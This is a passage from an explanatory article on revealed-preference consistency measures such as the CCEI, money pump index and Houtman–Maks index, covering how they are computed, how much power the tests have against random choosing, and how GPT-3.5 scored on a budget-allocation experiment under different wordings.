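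The same scheme works for a cycle of any length. Let the rounds $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_m$ form a cycle of revealed preferences, and let $t_{m+1}$ stand for $t_1$. In round $t_i$ the trader sells the bundle that the consumer wants and buys the next bundle in the cycle. The profit in that round is $p_{t_i} \cdot (x_{t_i} - x_{t_{i+1}})$. It is never negative, because a link in the cycle means that the next bundle cost no more than the chosen one. If the cycle violates GARP, at least one link is strict, so the total profit is positive. Dividing the total by what the consumer spent over the cycle gives

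$$\text{MPI} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{t_i} \cdot (x_{t_i} - x_{t_{i+1}})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{t_i} \cdot x_{t_i}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{t_i} \cdot x_{t_{i+1}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{t_i} \cdot x_{t_i}}.$$

The last fraction is the average of the cost ratios in the cycle, weighted by spending. The money pump index uses this average, while the CCEI uses the largest ratio. For the shopper who bought apples, then bread, then cheese, the money pump index is 3/6 = 0.5, the same as the CCEI. Raising Tuesday's price of cheese to 1.8 coins lifts the CCEI to 0.9 but lowers the money pump index only to 2.2/6, or 0.37, because the ratios for the other two links stay the same.

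#### Mean, median, maximum and total

A run can contain many cycles, each with its own value. Echenique and colleagues suggest summarising these values by their mean or median. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a 2013 comment with the same main title, showed that both are hard to compute for large datasets. They used the largest and smallest values instead, which a fast algorithm can compute.

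Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, calculate how much the trader could make from the whole run by reassigning all the bundles among all the rounds in the most profitable way. This amount is the *total money pump*, and it can also be read as a measure of waste. For a given utility function, the waste is the gap between what the consumer spent and the least they could have spent to reach the same total utility over all the rounds. Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals the smallest such gap over all well-behaved utility functions.

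But the total money pump tests a stricter hypothesis than GARP, so a positive total does not prove inconsistency. The consumer who bought more in the expensive festival period satisfied GARP, so their money pump index is 0, but a trader could still make 2 out of the 10 spent by swapping the bundles.

#### No trade takes place

Researchers calculate the money pump profit afterwards from a list of prices and purchases. No one has taken money from the consumer, although the name suggests it. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real traders could drive inconsistent consumers out of a market. Even in the story, the consumer pays the same prices for the same bundles as they would without the trader. The profit is money the consumer could have saved by buying in a different order.

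The 100-point task has no market in which the trader could buy. A money pump index of 0.2 does not show that a language model would accept a losing trade, because nobody has offered it one. Testing that would require an experiment in which the model faces a sequence of offers and can refuse them.

#### What counts as a large value

Echenique and colleagues calculated the money pump index for 494 households in a Midwestern US city, using two years of supermarket purchases grouped into 26 four-week periods. The 396 households that violated GARP had an average index of about 6% of food spending, or \$12.80 out of a typical monthly food bill of \$213. The same households looked more consistent on the CCEI, with an average shortfall of 2.6% when calculated only from pairs of choices. The correlation between the two measures was 0.78 for pairs, 0.63 for cycles of three and 0.52 for cycles of four.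 This decline would be expected if the CCEI depends on one link in a cycle and the money pump index depends on all of them, since longer cycles have more links on which the measures can differ.

The paper also tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations, since the data contained shelf prices but some customers had used coupons. When it allowed for errors as large as the typical coupon discount, the test could not reject rationality for any violation. However, the test's design makes it reject too rarely, and it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period. Price errors are also a weaker explanation for a language model's violations, because the experimenter writes the exact prices into the prompt and any noise has to come from the model's choices.

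### Three choices, scored three ways

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, works through a small example with three goods. The prices are $p_1 = (2, 1, 4)$, $p_2 = (2, 3, 1)$ and $p_3 = (2, 4, 3)$, and the consumer buys $x_1 = (1, 1, 2)$, $x_2 = (1, 2, 1)$ and $x_3 = (1, 1, 3)$. Here are the costs, with the consumer's actual spending in bold:

| | Cost of $x_1$ | Cost of $x_2$ | Cost of $x_3$ |
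|---|---|---|---|
| At prices $p_1$ | **11** | 8 | 15 |
| At prices $p_2$ | 7 | **9** | 8 |
| At prices $p_3$ | 12 | 13 | **15** |

The consumer could not have afforded $x_3$ in round 1. Every other comparison between the chosen bundle and an alternative reveals a strict preference, and these preferences form three cycles.

**Money pump index.** Choices 1 and 2 contradict each other. The trader makes 11 − 8 = 3 in round 1 and 9 − 7 = 2 in round 2, from total spending of 20, so the value of this cycle is 5/20 = 0.250. Choices 2 and 3 also contradict each other, with profits of 9 − 8 = 1 and 15 − 13 = 2 from spending of 24, which gives 3/24 = 0.125. The third cycle, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, has profits of 3, 1 and 3 from spending of 35, which gives 7/35 = 0.200. The opposite route, from 1 to 3 to 2, isn't a cycle of revealed preferences because $x_3$ was too expensive in round 1. The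 three values have a mean of 0.575/3, or about 0.192, a median of 0.200 and a maximum of 0.250.

**CCEI.** Kader does not calculate the other two indices for these choices, but they follow from the same table. For the CCEI, we need the largest cost ratio in each cycle:

- The cycle of choices 1 and 2 has ratios 8/11 and 7/9, and the larger is 7/9.
- The cycle of choices 2 and 3 has ratios 8/9 and 13/15, and the larger is 8/9.
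- The cycle of all three has ratios 8/11, 8/9 and 12/15, and the largest is 8/9.

The CCEI is the smallest of these three results, 7/9 or about 0.78. Once the budgets shrink to just below that level, only the preference for $x_1$ over $x_2$ remains.

**Houtman–Maks index.** The three choices together fail GARP, so at least one must be dropped. Choice 2 contradicts both choice 1 and choice 3, so dropping either of those still leaves a contradiction. Dropping choice 2 leaves a preference for $x_3$ over $x_1$ and none in the other direction, so the remaining two choices satisfy GARP. The index is therefore 2/3.

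All three cycles pass through choice 2, so the mean money pump index of 0.192 reflects one odd choice rather than three separate mistakes. The mean also weights all cycles equally, however much money they involve. The cycle of choices 1 and 2 has the highest percentage, but the trader would earn only 5 from it, compared with 7 from the longer cycle. Dean and Martin's minimum cost index (2016) is the smallest total saving one must disregard to break every cycle, as a share of all spending. Here it is 3/35, or about 0.09.

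### One lapse or a change of mind every period

In Kader's example all the indices indicate a moderate problem. They give different results in an example by Echenique, in which two consumers, Alice and Bob, each make ten choices with an income of 1. The prices are (1/3, 1) in odd periods and (1/2, 1/2) in even periods. Each consumer has two possible sets of tastes. Under the first, the consumer spends 10% of the income on the first good and 90% on the second, and under the other, the shares are reversed. Alice follows the first set of tastes in every period except the tenth. Bob switches between the two sets every period.

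| Bundle | Who buys it and when | Cost at odd-period prices | Cost at even-period prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.9) | Both, in all odd periods | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 1.8) | Alice, in periods 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 1.87 | 1 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | Alice in period 10, Bob in all even periods | 0.8 | 1 |

All the contradictions are between (0.3, 0.9) and (1.8, 0.2). In an odd period the consumer could have bought (1.8, 0.2) for 0.8 of what they spent, and in an even period they could have bought (0.3, 0.9) for 0.6 of what they spent. The larger ratio is 0.8, so both consumers have a CCEI of 0.8. Echenique uses the example to show that the CCEI does not reflect how much less stable Bob's preferences are.

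The Houtman–Maks index does register it. If we drop Alice's choice in period 10, the other nine all come from one set of tastes, so her index is 9/10. For Bob, every odd period contradicts every even period, so a consistent set can contain only odd periods or only even periods, and his index is 5/10.

Whether the money pump index separates Alice and Bob depends on the version. In any contradictory pair, the trader makes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 from spending of 2, which is 0.30. The average over pairs is therefore 0.30 for both consumers, even though Alice has 5 such pairs and Bob has 25. The maximum over all cycles is also 0.30 for both. The mean over cycles of every length is about 0.077 for Alice and 0.167 for Bob. This gap arises because the prices repeat, so longer cycles can include periods in which the next bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. The trader earns nothing in those periods,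 which lowers Alice's mean more than Bob's. With randomly drawn prices there would be almost no such ties. The total money pump separates them most sharply. The trader can profit from one swap with Alice, worth 0.6 of the 10 she spends, and from five swaps with Bob, worth 3 of his 10.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Houtman–Maks index | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Money pump index, mean over pairs | 0.30 | 0.30 |
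| Money pump index, mean over all cycles | 0.077 | 0.167 |
| Total money pump, share of spending | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The CCEI depends on the size of the worst violation, the Houtman–Maks index on the number of choices that must be removed to make the rest consistent, and the money pump index on the average sum a trader could extract from a violation. They are more informative together than alone. A model with a high CCEI and a low Houtman–Maks index contradicts itself often but never by much, as it might if it rounded its answers carelessly. A model with the opposite pattern is consistent apart from a few serious lapses.

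The CCEI can even be at its best value, 1, when the money pump index is close to its worst, which is also 1. Echenique and colleagues construct three choices for which this happens. In one version, the prices are (10, 0.1), (0.1, 10) and (1, 1), and the consumer spends 0.1, 0.1 and 1. In the first two rounds, the next bundle in the cycle would have cost as much as the one chosen. In the third round, it would have cost 0.01 instead of 1. The CCEI is 1 because of the two ties. The trader, however, would make 0.99 out of 1.2, or about 83%. More extreme prices bring this figure as close to 100% as one likes.

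Very small changes to two of the bundles would break the ties and make the choices consistent. The money pump index, which is not continuous, would then drop from 83% to 0, so this example is not enough to conclude that the CCEI is wrong.

The money pump index doesn't solve the problem of Ruth and Sam either, in which Ruth got the better CCEI even though her tastes changed completely. Her money pump index is 0.09 and Sam's is 0.19, so she still appears more rational. Echenique and colleagues argued in 2011 that the index can measure unstable preferences, because a larger shift in demand produces a larger profit for a given change in prices. That argument doesn't cover Ruth and Sam, who buy different goods whose prices change by different amounts. Echenique acknowledged in 2022 that the main point of his criticism of the CCEI also applies to the money pump index.

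### Scoring long runs

The CCEI is quick to compute, but the Houtman–Maks index and the exact mean or median money pump index are *NP-hard*. This means that no algorithm can compute them quickly in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Cherchye and colleagues prove that the Houtman–Maks index is hard to compute by using a well-known hard problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network with no line between any two. They construct a consumer with one round and one good for each point. In each round, the consumer buys one unit of that round's good at a price of 1. Every other good costs almost nothing if its point is joined to that round's point, and 2 if it isn't. Two choices then contradict each other only when their points are joined, so finding the largest consistent set of choices would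 solve the network problem. The same argument rules out any fast method that always gets within a fixed percentage of the right answer. But the construction needs as many goods as rounds, so it does not show that runs with two goods are hard to score.

The money pump index is hard to compute because there are so many possible cycles. Twenty-five rounds have about $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ of all lengths. Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four periods.

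#### Sampling the cycles

Kader's method estimates the mean without listing all the cycles. It works as follows:

1. Put the rounds in a random order.
2. Take every unbroken stretch of two or more rounds in that order, and close it into a cycle by linking its last round back to its first. Add every pair of rounds that are not next to each other. For $n$ rounds this gives $(n-1)^2$ cycles, or 576 for a run of 25.
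3. Keep the cycles that violate GARP and calculate the money pump index of each.
4. Weight each cycle by the inverse of how often it would turn up over all possible orders. Every pair turns up in every order, but in a run of 25 a given cycle of three turns up in only one order in 200. Without the weights, short cycles would dominate.
5. Repeat with new random orders, and divide the weighted sum of the values by the sum of the weights.

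The cycles from one order form a *cycle basis*, a set whose members can be added and subtracted to produce every other cycle. Kader proves that the calculation would give the exact mean if it used every possible order, and that the estimate approaches that mean as more orders are sampled. A similar calculation gives the median. The computation for each order grows only with the square of the number of rounds.

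On the supermarket data, about 1,200 random orders per household were usually enough to estimate the index, and the computation took seconds. The average index over the 396 inconsistent households was 0.0607, compared with 0.0610 when only cycles of up to four periods were counted. For 75 households, the largest and smallest cycle values are equal, so the exact index is known, and the estimates matched it.

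These households were easy to score because they had few violations, mostly in short cycles. Kader notes that if violations occurred only in very long cycles, a random order would rarely contain one, and the method would need an impractical number of samples. Highly inconsistent choices can come close to this. Bob's ten choices contain about 1.1 million cycles that violate GARP, and about nine in ten of these pass through at least eight of the ten periods. A model that answers erratically over hundreds of rounds could therefore be much harder to score than a household.

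#### Integer programs for the Houtman–Maks index

Exact methods for the Houtman–Maks index use integer programming, in which a solver searches over yes-or-no decisions and discards large groups of possibilities at once. Demuynck and Rehbeck (2023) gave each choice a number between 0 and 1, like a utility level, and a yes-or-no variable for whether the choice is kept. They also used a yes-or-no variable for each pair of choices to record which has the higher number. According to He and Hu, this program solves several classic datasets within a second, which made the exact index practical for ordinary experiments. But 1,000 choices require about a million pairwise variables.

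He and Hu remove the pairwise variables. Since consistency depends only on the signs of the cost differences, they can replace the differences with standard values that make the problem easier. Their program needs one yes-or-no variable and one number per choice. They compared it with the older program on simulated data, with a limit of one hour per dataset:

| Simulated choices | Demuynck and Rehbeck | He and Hu |
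|---|---|---|
| Noisy but mostly consistent, 1,000 choices | Not solved within an hour | 40 to 182 seconds on average |
| Random, two goods, 1,000 choices | Not solved | 292 seconds on average |
| Random, five goods, 200 choices | 8 of 10 datasets solved | 16 seconds on average |
| Random, five goods, 500 or 1,000 choices | Not solved | Not solved within an hour |

Rounding also caused an error in the older program. For one dataset of 500 choices, it returned a set of 487 as consistent, but that set violated GARP. He and Hu's program found the correct number, 486.

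This matters little for a single run of 25 rounds, but it matters for language models because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. To test whether one utility function fits all forty runs of the same model, a researcher has to score 1,000 choices at once. The datasets that still can't be scored, which have several goods and random choices, resemble what a very inconsistent model would produce.

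Longer runs of choices tend to score lower on the Houtman–Maks index, as they do on the CCEI. In He and Hu's simulations with two goods and the larger of two noise levels, the average index was 0.95 for 200 choices, 0.89 for 500 and 0.83 for 1,000, although the simulated consumer was equally noisy throughout. A model that answered 1,000 questions could therefore score lower than a person who answered 25, even if both made errors of the same size at the same rate.

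## How hard is the test to pass by chance?

If the budgets are badly chosen, someone who answers at random can get a perfect score on every index. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that when choices pass, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or almost any choices would have passed. To interpret a score, we need the test's *power*, the probability that it detects inconsistency when the choices are random.

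### Budgets that cross and budgets that don't

Picture each round of the 100-point task as a line on a graph, with dollars from asset A along the bottom and dollars from asset B up the side. The line runs from the payoff of putting all the points on A to the payoff of putting them all on B. Here are two pairs of rounds:

| | Dollars per point, round 1 | Dollars per point, round 2 | Line in round 1 | Line in round 2 |
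|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested pair | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 1, B 0.8 | (50, 0) to (0, 50) | (100, 0) to (0, 80) |
| Crossing pair | A 1, B 0.5 | A 0.5, B 1 | (100, 0) to (0, 50) | (50, 0) to (0, 100) |

In the nested pair, the second budget line lies entirely outside the first. Every bundle on the second line was too expensive in round 1, so the round 1 choice cannot be revealed preferred to the round 2 choice. Without that link, the choices cannot form a cycle, so any two answers are consistent with GARP.

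In the crossing pair, the lines meet where both assets pay about 33 dollars. A violation occurs when each chosen bundle lies below the other round's line. Round 1's bundle does so if the model puts less than a third of its points on A, and round 2's does so if the model puts less than a third on B. If the model picks each split uniformly at random, the chance that both happen is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. This pair of budgets therefore has a power of about 11%, and a random chooser passes about 89% of the time.

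Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, add two intermediate cases. Budget lines that meet only at a corner make a violation possible but extremely unlikely. Even inconsistent people will usually pass if the lines cross where hardly anyone chooses.

### Bronars's method

For longer runs, the usual way to find the power is to simulate it. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, took up an idea of Gary Becker's from 1962, that consumers might choose at random along their budget lines. His method has four steps:

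1. Take the budgets that the subject faced.
2. On each one, draw a random allocation that spends the whole budget, with all such allocations equally likely.
3. Check whether the simulated run violates GARP, and calculate its other scores.
4. Repeat many times. The share of simulated runs that violate GARP is the power.

By this measure, the 25-round design that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 has a power of 99.9%.

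The simulation also provides a benchmark for interpreting a subject's CCEI. Andreoni and colleagues applied it to two experiments on people, one about sharing money with a stranger and one about gambles. Random choosers had an average CCEI of 0.88 on the sharing budgets and 0.82 on the gambling budgets. A subject with a CCEI of 0.85 would therefore score lower than the average random chooser in the sharing experiment but higher in the gambling experiment.

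### Pass rate minus chance

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure in 1991 that takes chance into account, and Beatty and Crawford applied it to revealed preference:

$$\text{predictive success} = \text{pass rate} - \text{area}.$$

The *area* is the share of all possible behaviour that would pass the test, or 1 minus Bronars's power. Selten's measure of predictive success is the subjects' pass rate minus the area. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the subjects passed exactly as often as random choosers would.

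Suppose 95 out of 100 runs pass the test on the crossing pair of budgets. Random choosers pass it 89% of the time, so predictive success is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 80 out of 100 runs pass a longer test that random choosers pass 2% of the time, predictive success is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. The second result is much better evidence of consistency, even though fewer runs passed.

The correction can change the conclusion of a study. *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) tested 671 Spanish households, using eight quarters of spending on 14 categories of goods. The results imply that about 92% of the households satisfied GARP, but so did about 91% of random choices on the same budgets. Predictive success was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

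For the CCEI, Chen and colleagues similarly subtract the average score of random choosers on the same budgets from each run's score.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, build the comparison with chance into the hypothesis test. Their null hypothesis is that the consumer chooses at random, and they reject it only if the choices are close enough to utility maximisation. An ordinary GARP test instead treats the consumer as rational until the data show otherwise, which favours rationality when the data are unlikely to reveal violations.

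### Random choices that look like real ones

Real people don't spread their choices evenly along the budget line. Many choose round numbers, equal payoffs or all of one good. Andreoni and colleagues therefore favour a *bootstrap*, which builds synthetic subjects from real choices. For each budget, it picks one real subject at random and copies that subject's choice. The power is the share of synthetic subjects who violate GARP.

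An example adapted from theirs shows how the bootstrap differs from uniform draws. Suppose two people face the crossing pair. The first puts 80 points on A in both rounds, and the second puts 80 on B in both rounds. Each person's choices are consistent. A synthetic subject violates GARP if it copies the second person in round 1 and the first in round 2, which happens 25% of the time. If both people instead put 80 points on whichever asset has the better rate, no mixture of their choices violates GARP, so the bootstrap gives a power of 0%. Uniform draws give 11% in both cases because they don't depend on what people chose.

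The bootstrap is often the stricter benchmark, because synthetic subjects make plausible choices and are harder to beat than someone choosing evenly along the line. The two experiments that Andreoni and colleagues examined show that this isn't always so:

| | Sharing: violate GARP | Sharing: average CCEI | Gambles: violate GARP | Gambles: average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choices | 75% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.82 |
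| Bootstrap | 77% | 0.93 | 75% | 0.93 |
| Actual subjects | 9% | 0.998 | 44% | 0.98 |

On the CCEI, the bootstrap sets a higher bar in both experiments. On the pass rate, it sets a higher bar only for gambles.

The bootstrap can also exaggerate how erratic people are, since it may combine a generous person's choice on one budget with a selfish person's choice on the next. Andreoni and colleagues offer a weighted version that draws mostly from subjects who chose similarly on the other budgets. In the sharing experiment, the weighting cut the violation rate from 77% to as little as 15%, depending on how similar the subjects had to be, and no required degree of similarity is clearly correct.

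For repeated runs of one language model, a low violation rate in the bootstrap may reflect uniform preferences more than a weak test. Chen and colleagues built 10,000 synthetic subjects from the choices in their experiment. Between 95.4% and 99.8% of those built from human choices violated GARP, depending on the kind of goods, but only 7.9% to 26.3% of those built from GPT-3.5's choices did. The budgets were just as demanding for the model, but its runs were so alike that swapping choices between them changed little, as with the two people who both favoured the better rate.

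#### How close a passing run came to failing

Another of their methods, *jittering*, adds random noise to the choices in a single run and increases the noise until 5% of the noisy copies violate GARP. Someone who always equalises the payoffs chooses near the points where budget lines cross, so a tiny slip can produce a violation, whereas someone who puts everything on the asset with the better rate can make much larger slips and still pass. A pass from the first person is better evidence of precise choice, though both follow simple rules that pass on any budgets.

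### Rounds, prices and goods

#### More rounds

Each new round gives the chooser another chance to contradict an earlier choice. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that past choices can be used to predict which answers to the next budget would be consistent with them, and that this set can shrink but never grow as choices accumulate.

If we repeat the crossing pair so that each budget appears in $n$ rounds, a random chooser violates GARP with probability $(1 - (2/3)^n)^2$. This is 11% for 2 rounds in total, 31% for 4, 75% for 10 and 98% for 24.

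In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a shopper who passes the test after ten shopping trips with a student who guesses the answers to a ten-question multiple-choice exam. They prove that, with enough randomly drawn budgets, any chooser whose behaviour is far from rational will very probably fail the test. The proof assumes that choices change smoothly with prices and that the researcher knows a limit on how sharply they can change. They present the result as a theoretical foundation, since that limit may be hard to determine in practice. A language model that switches from splitting its budget evenly to spending it all on one good after a small price change would not meet the smoothness condition.

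#### Price differences

Suppose the two assets in the crossing pair pay 1 dollar and $r$ dollars per point, and the rates swap between rounds. A random chooser then violates GARP with probability $(r/(1+r))^2$. The table also gives the chance of a CCEI below 0.95:

| Lower rate $r$ | Random choosers who violate GARP | Random choosers with a CCEI below 0.95 | Lowest possible CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
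| 0.9 | 22% | 6% | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 12% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.10 |

Random choices produce frequent but small violations when the rates are close together, and rare but potentially severe ones when they are far apart. A researcher who uses the 0.95 threshold therefore needs moderate price differences, while one who only checks GARP can use smaller ones. Because power depends on the threshold, a figure calculated for GARP does not apply to a CCEI threshold of 0.95.

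#### More goods

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that if the number of rounds stays fixed, random choices become almost certain to pass the test as the number of goods grows. In their example with two budgets, 82% of possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% pass with three.

The crossing pair shows why if we extend it to many goods, half of which double in price between the rounds while the other half fall to half their price. A bundle with spending spread evenly over all the goods would be unaffordable in the other round, where it would cost (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 times the budget. A violation occurs only if the chooser, in both rounds, spends at least two-thirds of the budget on the goods that are cheaper in the other round. With two goods, a random allocation does this in a given round one time in three. With many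 goods, random differences in spending tend to cancel out, much as a long series of coin flips rarely gives two-thirds heads. The chance of a violation is 11% with 2 goods, 7% with 4, 2% with 10 and 0.4% with 20.

In the general proof, every cycle has at least one link that requires a lopsided bundle of this kind. The result assumes that price differences stay within fixed limits and don't shrink toward zero as goods are added. It describes the trend as the number of goods grows large, so adding one more good to a particular experiment doesn't necessarily lower its power.

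Crawford and Tian also simulated the standard 25-round design for human subjects, but with more goods. With 20 goods, 60% of random runs passed. In simulations with price differences like those in supermarket data, more than 90% of random runs passed with 10 rounds and 9 goods, and 95% passed with 50 rounds and 20 goods.

One way to make GARP harder to pass by chance is to test a more specific theory. For example, if preferences over food don't depend on how much clothing someone has, choices must also be consistent within each group of goods. With 24 goods and 10 rounds, nearly every random run satisfied GARP overall, but only about 7% also satisfied it within each of six groups of four goods. A model that failed this stricter test could still have consistent preferences, because its preferences for one group might depend on what it had from another.

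### What two goods cannot show

Using only two goods keeps the power high, but it rules out one kind of inconsistency. Any violation with two goods includes a pair of choices that contradict each other, so a cycle without such a pair, like that of the shopper who preferred apples to bread, bread to cheese and cheese to apples, cannot appear. A two-good experiment therefore cannot test whether a model that is consistent in every pair of choices would also be consistent across longer chains.

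Three goods are enough to distinguish the weak axiom from GARP. *Ever since Ellsberg* analyses an experiment in which 154 people divided their money among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. They knew that one state had a probability of a third, but not the probabilities of the other two. In a companion experiment, Dembo and colleagues (2026) told subjects that all three states were equally likely. With data like these, a researcher can count the runs that satisfy the weak axiom but violate GARP, each of which must contain a cycle of three or more choices. The test is also demanding, since only 20 of the 154 people were perfectly consistent.

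Most published experiments on language models nevertheless copy the human design of two goods and 25 rounds. This limit makes sense for people, since the human subjects in Chen and colleagues' study made 100 decisions in a session that took a median of about half an hour. Andrews notes that such data are much easier to collect from language models, and that GARP may be more restrictive in richer settings. Researchers could easily give a model three or more goods over hundreds of rounds. The number of rounds would have to grow with the number of goods to keep the test's power high, and the random benchmark would have to use the same budgets and number of rounds, since longer runs tend to score lower.

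## What did the first budget experiment on GPT-3.5 find?

Chen and colleagues published the first test of a language model on the 100-point task in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2023. They tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. With the standard wording, its choices were almost perfectly consistent, and more consistent than those of people making the same kind of decisions. When they described the same budgets in other ways, its consistency scores fell well below people's.

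### How the experiment worked

Chen and colleagues told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and to choose the solutions it liked most. They also insisted on an answer in every round, to stop it from replying that a language model cannot make decisions. Then they described the task and asked for 25 allocations at randomly drawn exchange rates. They repeated this 100 times for each of the four pairs of goods, for a total of 10,000 decisions. They set the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to 0, so the same prompt should nearly always produce the same answer.

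Three practice questions about each version tested whether the model understood the task. One was whether putting 90 points on an asset that pays 0.8 dollars per point could return 72 dollars. The model showed no misunderstanding in 25 trials.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the original study, lists the experiment among those that put all the questions of a run into a single prompt. The other rounds are therefore in the model's context while it answers, so the 25 answers in a run are not independent.

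For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 347 people, a representative sample of the US population, in July 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the standard wording or to one of two variations. The sample sizes in the paper's regressions imply that 115 people saw the standard wording. Everyone made 25 decisions about each pair of goods and received \$6. One person in 30 also received a bonus, which usually depended on one of their decisions. The food choices were hypothetical for people too, since anyone whose bonus was based on that task got a fixed \$50.

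### Scores in the standard wording

| | Risky assets | Now or in a month | Self or stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, average CCEI | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People, average CCEI | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, runs with no violation | 95% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| People with no violation | 61% | 79% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5, price correlation | −0.984 | −0.966 | −0.951 | −0.992 |
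| People, price correlation | −0.826 | −0.788 | −0.681 | −0.673 |

The paper gives the people's pass rates only indirectly, as predictive success, so the table adds back the 0.1% of random choosers who pass.

Random choosers had an average CCEI of about 0.72 on these budgets. People and the model both scored far higher, and close to each other. They differed much more in how often they passed GARP, especially on food, where fewer than half of the people passed. The model's GARP violations were usually small. The averages imply a mean CCEI of roughly 0.96 for the five inconsistent runs with risky assets and 0.98 for the 19 with a stranger.

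Chen and colleagues also calculated the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices. They plotted the results as curves without giving averages, and reported that the model did better than people on both indices for every pair of goods. The differences were significant at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the 1% level for the CCEI. A run with no violations has a perfect score on all the indices, so the extra indices could distinguish only among the remaining 43 of the 400 runs.

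The model's average CCEI was also higher than the 0.918 average across earlier studies of people, in which scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Those studies used different budgets, so the parallel experiment is the better comparison.

#### Did the model respond to prices?

A chooser can pass GARP while ignoring prices, for example by putting all 100 points on asset A every time. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured whether the model bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, using the rank correlation between the ratio of the two quantities and the ratio of the two prices. A value of −1 means that the relative quantity fell every time the relative price rose. The model's correlation was very close to −1, and people's correlations were further from it.

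Near-perfect scores on this correlation and on GARP are not enough to show that the model took account of the prices. Someone who puts 50 points on each good in every round, without reading the exchange rates, would get a correlation of exactly −1, because a fixed number of points buys less of a good when its price rises. They would also pass GARP, because an even split always maximises the product of the two quantities.

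### Preferences that follow the exchange rates

The estimates of the model's preferences are better evidence on this point. Chen and colleagues fitted the utility function

$$U(x_1, x_2) = \alpha \frac{x_1^{\rho}}{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\frac{x_2^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

to the runs and people with a CCEI of at least 0.95. The weight $\alpha$ belongs to the better of the two payoffs in the risk task, and otherwise to money today, money for oneself, or meat. The parameter $\rho$ describes how willing the chooser is to swap one good for the other. At $\rho = 1$ they put everything on the better deal, and as $\rho$ becomes very negative they aim for equal quantities.

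| | $\alpha$, GPT-3.5 | $\alpha$, people | $\rho$, GPT-3.5 | $\rho$, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Now or in a month | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Self or stranger | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

The estimates for people vary with the goods, while those for the model are all close to one half. People give their own money much more weight than a stranger's. They treat money today and in a month as almost interchangeable, so they tend to put everything on the date with the better rate.

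These values correspond to a simple rule. If $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are both exactly one half, and a point buys $M$ units of the first good or $N$ units of the second, then the best share of points to put on the first good is

$$\frac{M}{M+N}.$$

In other words, the chooser divides the points in proportion to the two exchange rates. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, this rule puts 80 points on the first good, and the four fitted functions put about 80, 78, 83 and 79 points there. The sample answers in the paper's appendix are similar. At these rates, the model kept 80 points for itself and gave 20 to the stranger, put 75 on today and 25 on next month, and put 70 on meat and 30 on tomatoes.

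GPT-3.5 responded to the exchange rates more strongly than someone who always splits the points evenly, but in nearly the same way whatever the goods were. Chen and colleagues describe the model as more patient and more concerned for others than people are. A model that copied the ratio of the two numbers and ignored dates and strangers would produce the same estimates, and the choices cannot show whether GPT-3.5 did this.

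The rule also gives up money when both payments are certain. At rates of 0.8 today and 0.2 in a month, it yields 64 dollars today and 4 in a month, while putting every point on today's payment would yield 80 dollars. This doesn't lower the CCEI, since someone might want some money on each date.

### The same budgets in another frame

Economists call the wording or format of a decision its *frame*. In one variation, Chen and colleagues changed only how they stated the prices. They replaced the standard wording, in which every point put on asset A "returns 0.8 dollars", with "every 1.25 points for Asset A returns 1 dollar". Apart from rounding, the two wordings describe the same budget, but a larger number means a better deal in the standard wording and a worse deal in the new one.

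In the other variation, the model saw a list of 11 bundles and had to name the best. The bundles were evenly spaced along the budget line, from all points spent on B to all points spent on A. The appendix gives a formula that would put most of the bundles off the line, but this appears to be a misprint.

| GPT-3.5 | Risky assets | Now or in a month | Self or stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
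| Average CCEI, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Average CCEI, points per unit | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| Average CCEI, 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| Runs with a CCEI below 0.9, points per unit | 34% | 48% | 88% | 49% |
| Runs with a CCEI below 0.9, 11 options | 51% | 32% | 33% | 55% |
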